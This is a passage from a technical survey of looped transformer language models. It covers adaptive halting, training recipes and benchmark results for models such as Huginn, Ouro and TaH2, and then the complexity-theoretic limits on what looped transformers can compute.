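The best positive result is in *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (You, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which converted Qwen3 models into looped ones by further training. In a version built like Ouro, where every token ran two iterations, the second iteration changed the loss by no more than 0.001 nats for 52% of tokens and raised it by more than that for another 22%.

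Their model, TaH2, has a small decider that outputs the probability of continuing after each iteration, and a token stops when that probability falls below 0.5. Training uses the same rule, so the model learns from the states at which its tokens stop. Whenever a token stops before the cap, training runs one more iteration, without learning from it, to check whether continuing would have lowered the loss. The measured gains become the decider's targets, and larger changes in the loss, in either direction, count for more. Like the mixture-trained models, TaH2 outputs a blend, but it blends predictions instead of hidden states and includes only the iterations that the token ran.

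| 1.7B model | Average score on ten benchmarks | Compute per token | Time at batch size 1 | Time at batch size 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loop | 37.7% | 1.00× | 1.00× | 1.00× |
| Always two iterations | 39.4% | 1.99× | 2.35× | 2.19× |
| TaH2, up to two | 40.6% | 1.21× | 1.34× | 1.30× |

TaH2 took about 40% less time than always looping and was more accurate. It was still 30% to 34% slower than the model without a loop, so it gains accuracy for a modest increase in time. The times come from one maths competition, while the scores cover maths, code, science questions and tool use. On competition maths at equal total compute, TaH2 scored 15.4%, compared with 12.0% for the non-looped model, which had stopped improving. The server could process tokens at different iterations in the same pass, which avoids much of the waiting, but You and colleagues timed batches of at most four.

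In *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers*, Frey, Shomali and colleagues (2026) let each of 12 layers repeat separately, up to three, five or seven times. Even without a penalty on iterations, the later layers learned to loop more than the early ones. With up to three iterations per layer, the model's loss on maths text was 1.69 bits per byte, compared with 2.16 for an ordinary 12-layer model and 1.80 for a 36-layer model of similar compute. The 36-layer model did better on commonsense questions, with 52.3% accuracy against 50.1%, which suggests that looping does not make up for the facts that extra weights can store. The iteration counts are expected steps, and each layer outputs a blend of all its iterations, so the experiment shows where repetition helps but does not show a saving in compute.

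### What would make halting pay

Wu and colleagues propose a test that a designer can run before training a head. If the repeated core accounts for a share $f$ of the compute at the cap $T$, then running $t$ iterations costs

$$c(t)=(1-f)+f\,\frac{t}{T}$$

of the full amount. In their models $f$ is about 0.79, so three of eight iterations cost 51% of the full amount, and even one iteration costs 31%. Here $t$ must be the number of iterations a pass runs, not the average per token.

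How much a model improves with depth also limits what a halting head can gain. If stopping a token early cannot beat running it to the cap, a head can improve on a headless model at the lower depth by at most the gap between that model and one run to the cap. For a head aiming at three iterations, Wu and colleagues put this gap at about 0.03 BPB for one text at a time and 0.01 for 32 at a time. Their models were not much better at eight iterations than at three. At 370M and 770M parameters, a headless model trained to always run three iterations did as well as the halting model. Ouro improves far more with depth, so the limit for its gate is higher.

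You and colleagues found that a second iteration made predictions worse for many tokens in their looped models, which suggests that this limit can be too strict. A head that stops those tokens after the first iteration can improve on the full-depth model. Halting is therefore most promising when extra iterations help some tokens greatly but do little for others or harm them, when the head is trained on measured gains under the halting rule it will use at inference, and when the server runs small batches or refills freed batch slots.

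None of this yet gives a network open-ended depth. When Wu and colleagues trained a repaired 140M model with a cap of 16, its loss improved by less than 0.001 BPB over the last ten iterations, while the baseline's improved by 0.024. The strong prior that made early stops usable seems to have left little for the later iterations to improve. TaH2's average lead over the non-looped model grew from 2.9 points at a cap of two to 4.8 at a cap of eight. But each cap required a separately trained model, so the gain came from training with more depth, not from running longer than in training.

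## Looped language models and what extra iterations buy

Halting saves little in a model that barely improves with depth, as Wu and colleagues found with the models they trained. A looped language model's gain from more iterations depends on its training and the task. Designers must also compare that gain with what an ordinary model could do with the same computation.

### How Huginn learns to loop

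Geiping and colleagues named their looped model Huginn. Its loop starts from random noise and receives the prelude's output at every iteration. Each training step runs the core a random number of times. Gradients flow back through only the last eight iterations, a shortcut called truncated backpropagation.

The draw for the iteration count $r$ is

$$\tau\sim\mathcal N\left(\log 32-\tfrac18,\ \tfrac12\right),\qquad r\sim\text{Poisson}(e^{\tau})+1 .$$

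The number of iterations drawn averages 33. Most draws are lower, but about one in twenty is above 64. Varying the count stops the model from relying on one depth. The random start encourages the loop to reach a result that depends on the text rather than the starting point. Truncating backpropagation keeps memory use constant, because training would otherwise store intermediate results from every iteration.

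A model may not learn to use its loop. In Geiping and colleagues' first large run, the core made the hidden states of all tokens nearly identical, and learning stalled. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous iteration, so it predicted equally well with 1 iteration and 32. The third run succeeded with extra normalisation in each layer and a lower learning rate.

Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters, with 1.5 billion in the prelude and coda, 1.5 billion in the core and 0.5 billion in the vocabulary embeddings. It was trained on about 800 billion tokens, a large share of them code and mathematics. At 32 iterations, a forward pass takes about as much compute as one through an ordinary model with 2 + 32 × 1.5 = 50 billion parameters.

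### Huginn's results by iteration

More iterations help Huginn on nearly every task, but the gains shrink at different rates. These are accuracies in percent:

| Iterations | Science questions (SciQ) | Easier school science (ARC-Easy) | Exam questions (MMLU) | Resolving pronouns (WinoGrande) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.8 | 57.2 | 23.3 | 55.2 |
| 8 | 91.5 | 66.1 | 24.9 | 55.6 |
| 16 | 93.6 | 68.4 | 29.2 | 57.8 |
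| 32 | 93.5 | 69.9 | 31.4 | 59.4 |

Scores on SciQ level off by 16 iterations, and those on ARC-Easy rise only 3.8 points after the eighth. MMLU scores start at chance level, 25%, and are still rising at 32 iterations. Geiping and colleagues describe performance on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, as close to its peak at 8 iterations, but their table shows scores of 45.1% at 8, 48.7% at 16 and 65.2% at 32. The jump between 16 and 32 may reflect a difference in scoring between rows of the table.

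Extra iterations help Huginn most on school maths. On GSM8K, it scores 0% with one iteration and 34.8% with 32, or 42.1% with more lenient answer matching. A version tested at 64 iterations scored 38.6%, or 47.2% with lenient matching, but it also used weights averaged over many checkpoints, so the gain may not come from the extra iterations.

More iterations also help when the prompt contains more worked examples. On the harder ARC questions, accuracy levels off after 8 to 12 iterations with no examples, after about 20 with one example, and after 32 with 25 to 50 examples. These iteration counts are all within the range used in training.

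Geiping and colleagues stop Huginn's iterations when the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities from successive iterations falls below 0.0005. This rule needs no halting head or training, and it barely changed the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, which went from 5.63 to 5.56. Questions about moral scenarios took 3.5 more iterations on average than high-school mathematics. The rule measures how quickly a prediction settles, which may not match how hard people find the question.

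When a token stops early, later tokens read its most recent keys and values, as in Wu and colleagues' repaired models. Geiping and colleagues also tested a smaller cache in which later iterations overwrite earlier ones. With 16 slots, iteration 17 replaces the entry from iteration 1, so the next token's first iteration reads its predecessor's seventeenth. The hidden chain of computation can then grow with the text, which it cannot do when each iteration has a separate cache. With only four slots, the model scored 5.86 on MT-Bench, so saving memory did not reduce quality on that benchmark.

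### Ouro and converted models

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained Ouro on 7.7 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as many as Huginn. Ouro repeats its whole stack, with no prelude or coda. The stack has 24 layers in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 48 in the 2.6-billion one. Training began with eight iterations, but the developers reduced the number to four after the loss spiked and gradients became unstable. They made the larger model by duplicating the smaller one's layers partway through training.

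Zhu and colleagues compare the base models with ordinary models of up to 12 billion parameters. The Qwen3 models shown here are about three times the size of the Ouro models beside them:

| Benchmark | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (MATH500) | 82.4 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 78.9 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
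| Coding (HumanEval) | 74.4 | 77.4 | 78.7 | 84.8 |

The table supports the claim that Ouro performs better for its number of stored parameters, but four passes through 1.4 billion parameters take more compute per token than one pass through 4 billion. Ouro 1.4B still took less than half the training compute of Qwen3 4B, by a rough count of parameters, iterations and tokens, because Qwen3 was trained on far more tokens (36 trillion). The two families were also trained on different data, and Ouro's final pre-training stage included many questions with worked solutions, so we can't tell from these results how much of the effect comes from the loop and how much from the data.

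Variable depth also complicated later training with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, because fast text-generation software is designed for models in which every token follows the same path. Zhu and colleagues found no significant gain from their workaround or from training at a fixed four iterations, perhaps because the models had already learned most of what they could from examples.

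Developers can also add a loop to a model after ordinary pre-training, as You and colleagues did when they converted Qwen3 into TaH2. The middle layers are the natural place for the loop. Geiping and colleagues cite evidence that middle layers in ordinary transformers are largely interchangeable, while the first and last layers do distinct work. *SMELT* (2026), a study of looping under matched budgets, also cites Kapl and colleagues, who found that looping a middle block worked best of the placements they tried.

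### The price of shared weights

Running a block four times takes as much computation as running four different blocks. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) measures how much of the benefit remains when the weights are shared, using 116 training runs of models that all apply 20 layers to each token. The ordinary model has 20 distinct layers. The looped models have a two-layer prelude, a two-layer coda and a core of eight, four or two layers that runs two, four or eight times, respectively. Computation per token stays almost constant, but the parameter count drops to 61%, 41% or 31% of the ordinary model's.

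They fitted the loss $L$ with the formula

$$L=E+A\,\big(N_{\text{once}}+r^{\varphi}N_{\text{rec}}\big)^{-\alpha}+B\,D^{-\beta},$$

where $N_{\text{once}}$ counts the parameters used once, $N_{\text{rec}}$ those in the loop, $r$ the iterations and $D$ the training tokens. $E$, $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. The exponent $\varphi$ gives the value of repetition. At 1, repeating a block would be as good as adding new ones, and at 0 it would achieve nothing.

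The fitted exponent was 0.46, with a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.53. Consider a hypothetical model with 100 million parameters outside the loop and 100 million inside, whose loop runs four times. Since $4^{0.46}$ is about 1.89, it performs like an ordinary model with 289 million parameters but uses as much compute per token as one with 500 million. In the paper's example, a 410-million-parameter model with four iterations matches an ordinary 580-million-parameter model but takes as much compute to train as a 1-billion-parameter one.

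At equal training compute, the looped models therefore had higher loss at every budget, by 0.03 to 0.06 nats with two iterations and 0.09 to 0.12 nats with eight. In a test with about 20 times the largest of these budgets, the gap was still 0.061 nats at four iterations.

The exponent also depends on how the loop is built and trained. Truncated backpropagation, which Huginn uses, lowered the exponent to 0.38, so each iteration helped less. It still improved the loss for a given compute budget, presumably because each training step used less compute and the model could train on more data. Hyperconnections, which carry several parallel streams of state between iterations, raised the exponent to 0.65. Schwethelm and colleagues found no design in which repeating layers worked as well as adding new ones.

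### Matching parameters as well as compute

Looping reduced the parameter counts of the dense models in that study. A mixture-of-experts model can make up the loss by storing more experts, which lets *SMELT* compare looped and ordinary models with nearly equal compute per token, total parameters and key-value cache. One of its ordinary models has 12 layers, a width of 1,280 and 192 experts per layer. The looped counterpart runs its middle six layers twice, for 18 layer passes in total. A narrower width of 1,056 offsets the extra passes, and 288 experts per layer restore the parameter count.

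Under these conditions, looping reduced the training compute needed to reach the same loss by 6.8% to 10.0% at a budget of $10^{20}$ operations and by 14.7% to 18.0% at $10^{21}$. The largest models had 54 billion parameters outside the embeddings. The savings are estimates from fitted curves and have wide intervals, with the 14.7% figure ranging from 8% to 25%. The comparison also matches the number of operations rather than running time, and the looped model has more layers to run in sequence.

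A test of loop counts on a smaller model shows how quickly the advantage shrinks:

| Passes through the middle layers | Layers run | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1.9445 |
| 2 | 18 | 1.9257 |
| 3 | 24 | 1.9385 |
| 4 | 30 | 1.9360 |

Each result comes from a single training run, so the ranking of three and four passes means little. An ordinary model with 18 distinct layers, matched in the same way, had a loss of 1.9542, worse than the 12-layer one. Extra depth lowered the loss only when the layers shared weights. *SMELT* suggests that repeated layers may be easier to train because they receive learning signals from both passes.

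In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead matched models by training time on real hardware. Their largest model, Loopie-20B-A2B, stores 20 billion parameters and uses 2 billion per token. It runs each layer twice before moving to the next, so three layers would run in the order 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. Storing fewer layers frees memory, which lets each processor handle twice as much text at once. Gao and colleagues used the resulting speed-up to train a wider model with 27 layers, compared with 48 in their ordinary 30-billion-parameter model.

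Loopie trailed the ordinary model at first but overtook it after about 600 billion of 800 billion training tokens. Its layers did about 1.42 times as much arithmetic as the ordinary model's in roughly the same time. The result therefore supports looping where memory limits training speed, but doesn't show that looping helps when both models do the same amount of arithmetic.

### Why recent models loop about twice

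The second pass gives the largest return. With Schwethelm and colleagues' exponent of 0.46, it adds 38% of the value of a new block, the third adds 28% and the fourth 23%, while each costs a full block's computation. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models that run a four-layer block up to 12 times. Accuracy followed

$$\text{accuracy}=\alpha\log D+\beta,$$

where $D$ is the number of layers run, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are again fitted constants. Under this formula, going from one pass to two gains as much as going from six to twelve.

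With a fixed budget, each additional pass leaves less for width, stored layers or training data. Gao and colleagues therefore chose two passes, the number at which they found looping had the greatest benefit relative to adding stored layers. Using two passes also limits cache growth in designs that store keys and values for every iteration. Nanbeige4.2-3B, the open model with 22 stored blocks, also runs its stack twice.

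*LoopCoder-v2* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the sharpest drop after two passes. It used 18 trillion tokens to train versions of its 7-billion-parameter coding model that make one to four passes. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to repair real software, the score rose from 43.0% with one pass to 64.4% with two, then fell to 27.6% with three.

This is weak evidence against using three iterations in an ordinary loop, because LoopCoder-v2 runs its passes in parallel to avoid delay. A token's second pass starts from the previous token's first-pass state, combined with the token's own embedding. The model can then compute the first pass for one token alongside the second pass for the previous token. Yang, Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to this mismatch between a token and its starting state, whose harm stays about constant with each pass while the benefit of another pass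 shrinks. An ordinary loop has no such mismatch. The second pass also roughly doubles the arithmetic, though it adds little delay, so the rise from one pass to two is not a compute-matched gain.

Two iterations is therefore a good choice under particular constraints, mainly limited training compute. *SMELT* reports that Prairie and colleagues held the number of parameters fixed and found that the best number of iterations grew with the compute budget. A designer who must fit a model into little memory may reasonably use more iterations than one who wants the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training compute.

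### Reasoning gains and stored facts

Looping recovers much more of a large model's reasoning ability than of its factual knowledge. The clearest comparison is in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, where Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained four models on the same 336 billion tokens. Two were ordinary models, one with 28 layers and 730 million parameters and the other with 112 layers and 2.9 billion parameters. The other two stored 28 layers but ran 112 by repeating layers. One of these looped models ran the whole stack four times, as Ouro does. The other ran an eight-layer prelude once, 12 middle layers eight times, and an eight-layer coda once.

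| Benchmark | 28 layers | Whole-stack loop | Middle loop | 112 layers | Gap closed by middle loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 29.1 | 55.0 | 62.0 | 64.2 | 94% |
| Questions about a passage (DROP) | 31.0 | 36.4 | 39.0 | 40.9 | 81% |
| Competition maths (MATH500) | 12.8 | 20.8 | 32.8 | 47.6 | 57% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 39.9 | 46.3 | 47.3 | 54.9 | 49% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 25.2 | 28.5 | 28.6 | 38.8 | 25% |

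The middle loop nearly matches the 112-layer model on school maths with a quarter of the parameters. On trivia, where the model must already know the answer, it closes only a quarter of the gap. Extra computation may help a model retrieve or use facts it already has, so the small trivia gain does not show that looping stores more facts.

Zhu and colleagues tested knowledge storage separately and estimated that models hold about 2 bits per parameter with or without looping. In the same controlled experiments, looping greatly improved performance on tasks that required combining facts. These results fit the theory that the number of parameters determines how much a model can store, and that extra iterations give it more steps for using the stored knowledge.

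Huginn's result on OpenBookQA, a science test, is weaker evidence for the division than it looks. When Geiping and colleagues gave the model a relevant fact before each question, its score rose from 38.2% to 49.2%, which they take as a sign that it reasons well but has memorised few facts. But two ordinary models in the same table gained slightly more from the same help. Pythia-12B gained 12.6 points and a version of OLMo-7B gained 11.6, compared with 11.0 for Huginn.

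Huang and colleagues also tested parts of Huginn's design separately. Feeding the prelude's output into every iteration raised scores on tasks that depend on instructions or examples in the prompt, by 6.6 points on a set of varied reasoning problems and 5.5 on one coding test. It lowered the two maths scores by 2.5 and 3.6 points. Starting from a random state did not consistently help. The complete Huginn design still beat the Ouro design on all ten benchmarks.

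### Running past the training depth

Huginn's result at 64 iterations is a poor test of depth extrapolation, because the model had sometimes run that long in training. Ouro is a better test because it spent most of its training at four iterations. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* that the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro model's GSM8K performance was 20.47% below its peak after eight iterations. But Zhu and colleagues report that Ouro gave fewer harmful responses on a safety test as they added iterations, including beyond four.

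To find out why accuracy falls, Yang, Han and colleagues trained single-layer loops to add four-digit numbers. The models ran four iterations in training and many more in testing. How they failed depended mainly on where the layer normalised its hidden state $h$. In simplified form, the two arrangements are

$$h_{t+1}=h_t+f(\text{Norm}(h_t))\qquad\text{and}\qquad h_{t+1}=\text{Norm}\big(h_t+f(h_t)\big),$$

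where $f$ is the layer's computation.

In the first arrangement, each iteration adds to the state and nothing scales it back down, so the state grows out of the range the output layer was trained on. Accuracy holds for a few iterations past the training depth and then collapses. In the second, normalisation keeps the state bounded, but the loop settles into states that give wrong answers. Adding a prelude and coda fixed neither problem. Training with random iteration counts, as in Huginn, preserved accuracy for many more iterations in loops of the first kind.

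Yang, Han and colleagues' own method, STARS, trains the loop to settle at a stable fixed point $h^*$. Near such a point, an iteration changes the remaining distance approximately as

$$h_{t+1}-h^*\approx J\,(h_t-h^*),$$

where the matrix $J$ describes how small changes in the state affect the next state. The distance eventually shrinks if the spectral radius of $J$, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1. In one dimension, a value of 0.8 would leave 11% of an initial error after ten iterations, whereas 1.1 would enlarge it 2.6 times. STARS penalises a cheap estimate of the spectral radius and also varies the number of iterations in training.

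STARS made accuracy on addition reliable at greater depths. On GSM8K, it raised Ouro's peak accuracy by 4.01% and reduced the drop after that peak from 20.47% to 8.26%, but the model still got worse when it ran for too many iterations.

The rule that Huang and colleagues used for feeding the input into the loop addresses drift more directly. Before each iteration it computes

$$\tilde z_t=\alpha\odot z_t+\delta\odot(We),\qquad \alpha=\exp\big(-\delta\odot\exp(a)\big),$$

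where $z_t$ is the current state, $e$ the prelude's output, $\odot$ multiplication entry by entry, and $W$, $a$ and $\delta$ are learned. Since $\delta$ is always positive, every entry of $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The old state therefore shrinks a little before the new input arrives, which should limit build-up. Their main comparisons used the same number of iterations in training and testing, so they do not show whether this helps at greater depths.

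Stability also has limited value for open-ended search, because once the state reaches a fixed point, further iterations neither harm nor improve it. Huginn's stopping rule has the same weakness, because a prediction can settle on a wrong answer as easily as on a right one. Neither Huginn's gains within its training range nor STARS's steadier accuracy at greater depths passes the first test, because neither shows a model making progress on problems harder than those in training.

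## What looped transformers can compute in principle

The looped models described so far gained little from running past their training depth. Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, can help show whether the architecture sets that limit. Its theorems describe what some choice of weights could compute as the input length $n$ grows, but do not establish whether training would find those weights.

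### The limit of a fixed depth

A transformer with a constant number of layers can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve with a depth that stays the same however long the input is. A majority gate outputs 1 when most of its inputs are 1. Gates can take any number of inputs, and the number of gates can grow polynomially with the input length.

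Counting and long addition are in TC⁰. Most researchers believe that graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one point in a network to another, is not. They believe the same of the harder regular languages, which require tracking a state through a series of updates, for example the order of five cards through a thousand shuffles. Nobody has proved either claim, so the results below depend on standard conjectures.

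Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) show in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a fixed-depth transformer stays in TC⁰ even if its width grows polynomially in $n$. However, a number of iterations proportional to $\log n$ is enough to solve both problems.

### Pointer doubling

So few iterations can be enough because each one can double the distance covered. Take nine positions, numbered 0 to 8, where each stores a pointer to the next and the last points to itself. Walking from position 0 along this eight-link chain takes eight steps. In pointer doubling, every position instead looks up the pointer stored at the place it points to, and adopts it:

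$$\text{next}_{t+1}(i)=\text{next}_t\big(\text{next}_t(i)\big).$$

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer at the start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| After 1 iteration | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| After 2 iterations | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| After 3 iterations | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Position 0 reaches the end in three iterations, and a chain of 1,024 links would take ten. Attention can do each lookup by using the pointer as the query, each position's number as its key and the pointer stored there as the value. The method reduces depth but does more work in total. Updating all nine positions three times takes 27 lookups, while a walk from position 0 takes eight.

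*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* gives a similar result for the $p$-hop problem. The task is to find the previous occurrence of the current letter in a text, move to the letter after it, and repeat this $p$ times. A single layer can solve it in $\lfloor\log_2 p\rfloor+2$ iterations, which is seven for 32 hops.

### Connectivity and state tracking in log n iterations

Merrill and Sabharwal apply doubling to whole graphs. Let $B_t(i,j)$ be true if a path of at most $2^t$ links leads from point $i$ to point $j$. Each iteration then computes

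$$B_{t+1}(i,j)=\text{there is a } k \text{ with } B_t(i,k) \text{ and } B_t(k,j).$$

After $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ iterations, this covers every path that matters in a graph of $n$ points. The construction has a 17-layer prelude, a two-layer core and a one-layer coda. This is closer to search than following a chain is, because the hidden states represent every candidate midpoint $k$. But the network checks the midpoints in parallel and does not rank them.

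Checking them all requires $n^3$ padding tokens, which are blank tokens added to the input to hold intermediate results. A graph of 128 points needs seven iterations, 17 + 2 × 7 + 1 = 32 layers in total, and about 2.1 million padding tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 80 layers would handle 2.1 billion points and call this limit practically unbounded, but that many points would need about $10^{28}$ padding tokens.

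A looped transformer can recognise any regular language without padding by running an eight-layer core $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ times on a string of $n$ symbols, then a nine-layer coda once. A string of 1,024 symbols therefore takes 8 × 10 + 9 = 89 layers. A construction with separate weights for each layer needs only 45 for the same length.

Three assumptions support these theorems:

- **Precision.** Each number has on the order of $\log n$ bits, enough to store a position's number.
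- **Attention.** Each attention head attends only to the best match, or equally to all the best matches if several tie.
- **Uniformity.** The same weights work for every input length, and only the number of iterations changes.

Without some uniformity condition, the theory would imply that networks can solve uncomputable problems. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) give the example of deciding whether the $N$th computer program ever halts, with $N$ encoded as the length of the input. No algorithm can answer this for every $N$, but a separate network for each length could have the right answer built in.

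### Padding and powers of log n

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, worked out what transformers can compute when padding adds width and looping adds depth. They allow any polynomial number of padding tokens and a number of iterations proportional to a power of $\log n$, where $n$ is the input length. They identify exactly the class of problems that such transformers can solve.

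| Growth in iterations | Class of problems | Value at $n$ = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| constant | TC⁰ | – |
| $\log n$ | TC¹ | 10 |
| $(\log n)^2$ | TC² | 100 |
| any fixed power of $\log n$ | NC | – |

TC¹ and TC² use the same gates as TC⁰, but their circuit depth grows as $\log n$ and $(\log n)^2$. NC contains the problems that a polynomial number of parallel processors can solve in time bounded by a power of $\log n$. The last column leaves out constant factors.

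In the proof for fixed depth, each padding token represents one assignment of positions to the variables in a logical formula. With $n^k$ tokens, the model can check every assignment of $k$ variables at once. To solve harder problems, the model converts the input into a description of a circuit and evaluates that circuit level by level, using more iterations for deeper circuits.

Transformers whose number of iterations is limited to a power of $\log n$ probably can't solve some problems that ordinary computers solve efficiently. One example is evaluating an arbitrary circuit, whose depth may be far greater than any power of $\log n$. These transformers can't do this unless NC equals P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time.

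Svete and colleagues tested which assumptions the results depend on. With constant precision, padded looped transformers drop from TC¹ to AC¹, and from $\mathrm{TC}^d$ to $\mathrm{AC}^d$ for larger $d$. They lose the majority gates that TC circuits have and AC circuits lack, because a constant-precision model cannot count without limit. Precision beyond $\log n$ bits adds no computational power, and neither does extra width once each position can store its own index. They also regard text diffusion models as a way to add parallel computation through padding.

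### A loop as a programmable computer

In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) chose a transformer's weights by hand so that the loop runs programs. The program is part of the input, and the repeated block contains only the procedure for carrying out one instruction. One section of the input holds the instructions, another holds the data in memory, and a scratchpad holds the work in progress and a program counter, which is the address of the next instruction. Every position carries its address in binary.

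The only instruction, SUBLEQ, takes two memory addresses, $a$ and $b$, and an instruction $c$. It subtracts the number at $a$ from the number at $b$ and stores the result at $b$. If the result is zero or negative, the program jumps to instruction $c$. Otherwise, it moves to the next instruction. This instruction is enough to write any computer program.

One iteration runs one instruction using nine layers:

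1. Attention copies the instruction at the program counter's address into the scratchpad.
2. Attention fetches the two numbers.
3. Feed-forward layers subtract them in binary.
4. Attention writes the result back to memory.
5. Feed-forward layers check its sign and update the program counter.
6. A last layer rounds away small errors left by soft attention.

For example, suppose $a$ holds 3, $b$ holds 5, and the program subtracts $a$ from $b$ until the result is no longer positive. The first iteration leaves 2 at $b$. The second runs an instruction that subtracts zero from zero, which always jumps back to the start. The third leaves −1 at $b$, so the program jumps to its stop instruction, which subtracts zero and jumps to itself. Further iterations therefore leave the state at a fixed point. If $b$ had started at 50, the same weights would have needed more iterations to reach the stop instruction.

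A more general version can also apply functions such as matrix multiplication. With at most 13 layers, it can invert matrices approximately or train a small neural network by gradient descent.

A looped transformer can search in principle, because a programmer could write a maze solver or a game-playing search in this language and the loop would run it if it fitted in memory. This does not show that trained models search, and Giannou and colleagues caution that their method of choosing weights has nothing in common with how language models are trained.

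### Where loops and chain of thought each win

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* proves that a looped transformer can reproduce a written chain of thought in its hidden states. To replace $m$ written tokens, it adds $m$ dummy tokens to the input and runs $m$ iterations. Each iteration fills in one dummy position using the result at the previous position. The looped block needs only a few more layers than the model that writes the chain of thought. The theorem assumes a fixed input length and deterministic token selection.

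This construction saves no sequential steps. A chain of 1,000 tokens becomes 1,000 iterations, each processing the whole input, and the same reasoning is no longer readable. The theorem is compatible with Merrill and Sabharwal's conclusion that padded loops are weaker than chain of thought. Their result limits the loop to a power of $\log n$ iterations, while a chain of thought can be much longer.

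A looped transformer can sometimes do more than a chain of thought in the same number of steps. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) represents a problem as a graph of calculations, some of which depend on the results of others. A chain of thought can work through them one per token, so its length grows with the total number of calculations. A loop can do all the calculations at one level of the graph in a single iteration, so the number of iterations grows with the longest chain of dependencies. Adding 1,024 numbers in pairs, as described earlier, takes 1,023 additions but only ten levels.

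In general, a looped transformer with $(\log n)^k$ iterations can solve every problem in TC$^k$, while the same number of chain-of-thought steps stays within TC$^{k-1}$. At $k=1$, a chain of thought with about $\log n$ steps therefore stays within TC$^0$, the same limit as a fixed-depth transformer.

Comparing the two methods by number of steps favours the loop, because each iteration updates every position. In the addition example, ten iterations over 1,024 positions make 10,240 updates, about ten times the number of tokens in the chain of thought. Xu and Sato argue that the delays are still comparable, because generating tokens one at a time leaves much of the hardware idle. They also allow a separate model for each input length, with a width that grows polynomially with that length, which is a much weaker uniformity condition than using the same weights for every length.

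Chain of thought has the advantage when a problem calls for randomness. Counting the ways to colour a graph so that linked points differ is generally intractable, but random sampling can estimate some such counts well. A model that samples its tokens can run these methods. Xu and Sato prove that chain of thought can therefore approximate some counts and sample from some distributions that latent reasoning cannot. Their result assumes a deterministic loop, so it does not apply to a loop with its own source of random numbers.

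### Memory and the unbounded loop

Removing the cap on iterations still leaves a loop with finite memory. Suppose the model has $n$ positions, with $d$ numbers at each and $p$ bits per number. Its state then has $ndp$ bits, so the number of possible states is

$$2^{ndp}.$$

A toy model with two positions, three numbers at each and two bits per number has 12 bits and 4,096 possible states. If it runs for 4,096 iterations, it passes through 4,097 states including the first, so at least two must be identical. The next state depends only on the current one and the fixed input, so once a state repeats, the model cycles through the same states forever and further iterations cannot produce a new answer.

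The argument requires a deterministic loop. If the block also receives the iteration number, as in the Universal Transformer, that counter is part of the state and its bits count toward the total.

No real model will run long enough to go through all its possible states. With 4,096 numbers of 16 bits, the state at a single position has 65,536 bits, or 8 kilobytes, and roughly $10^{19,728}$ possible values. The practical limit on search is how much the state can hold at once. In the earlier example of a four-move lookahead, five bits can identify one of the 30 legal moves, so each of the 810,000 lines of play takes 20 bits. One position can store at most 3,276 lines, so storing them all would take at least 248 positions used for nothing else.

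Depth-first search needs far less memory, because it keeps only the line it is exploring and the best result so far. But it examines the lines one after another, so it needs more iterations. Padding gives a loop more memory, but the amount is fixed before the loop starts. A chain of thought adds a position with every token, so its memory grows until it reaches the model's maximum context length.

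No matter how long it runs, a looped transformer with polynomial padding cannot solve problems outside PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

Transformers can be Turing-complete, or able to carry out any computation, only if this memory limit is removed, because a Turing machine has an unlimited tape. According to Giannou and colleagues, earlier proofs typically need very high or infinite precision, which would let one number store a whole tape in its digits. Their own SUBLEQ computer is also universal only with infinite memory. The transformer they constructed has a fixed number of positions and bits per integer, so it must eventually repeat a state. Any laptop has the same limitation but is still useful because its memory is large, whereas 1,000 positions of the size above hold only about 8 megabytes.

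### What training finds

The theorems about hard attention do not transfer directly to trained models, whose softmax gives some weight to every position. A model can learn to concentrate its attention, but Merrill and Sabharwal note that any fixed degree of concentration fails on long enough inputs. Svete and colleagues prove that softmax attention can match hard attention if the degree of concentration can vary with input length. They leave open whether one fixed set of weights could do this at every length, as the strictest uniformity condition requires.

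Within the lengths seen in training, models often learn what the theory predicts. Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers, without loops, to track the order of five objects through sequences of up to 1,024 rearrangements. For each model they recorded the longest sequence it could follow with at least 95% accuracy. With the best training run at each depth, the number of layers needed was close to

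$$\text{layers}=4.8\log_2 n-15.8.$$

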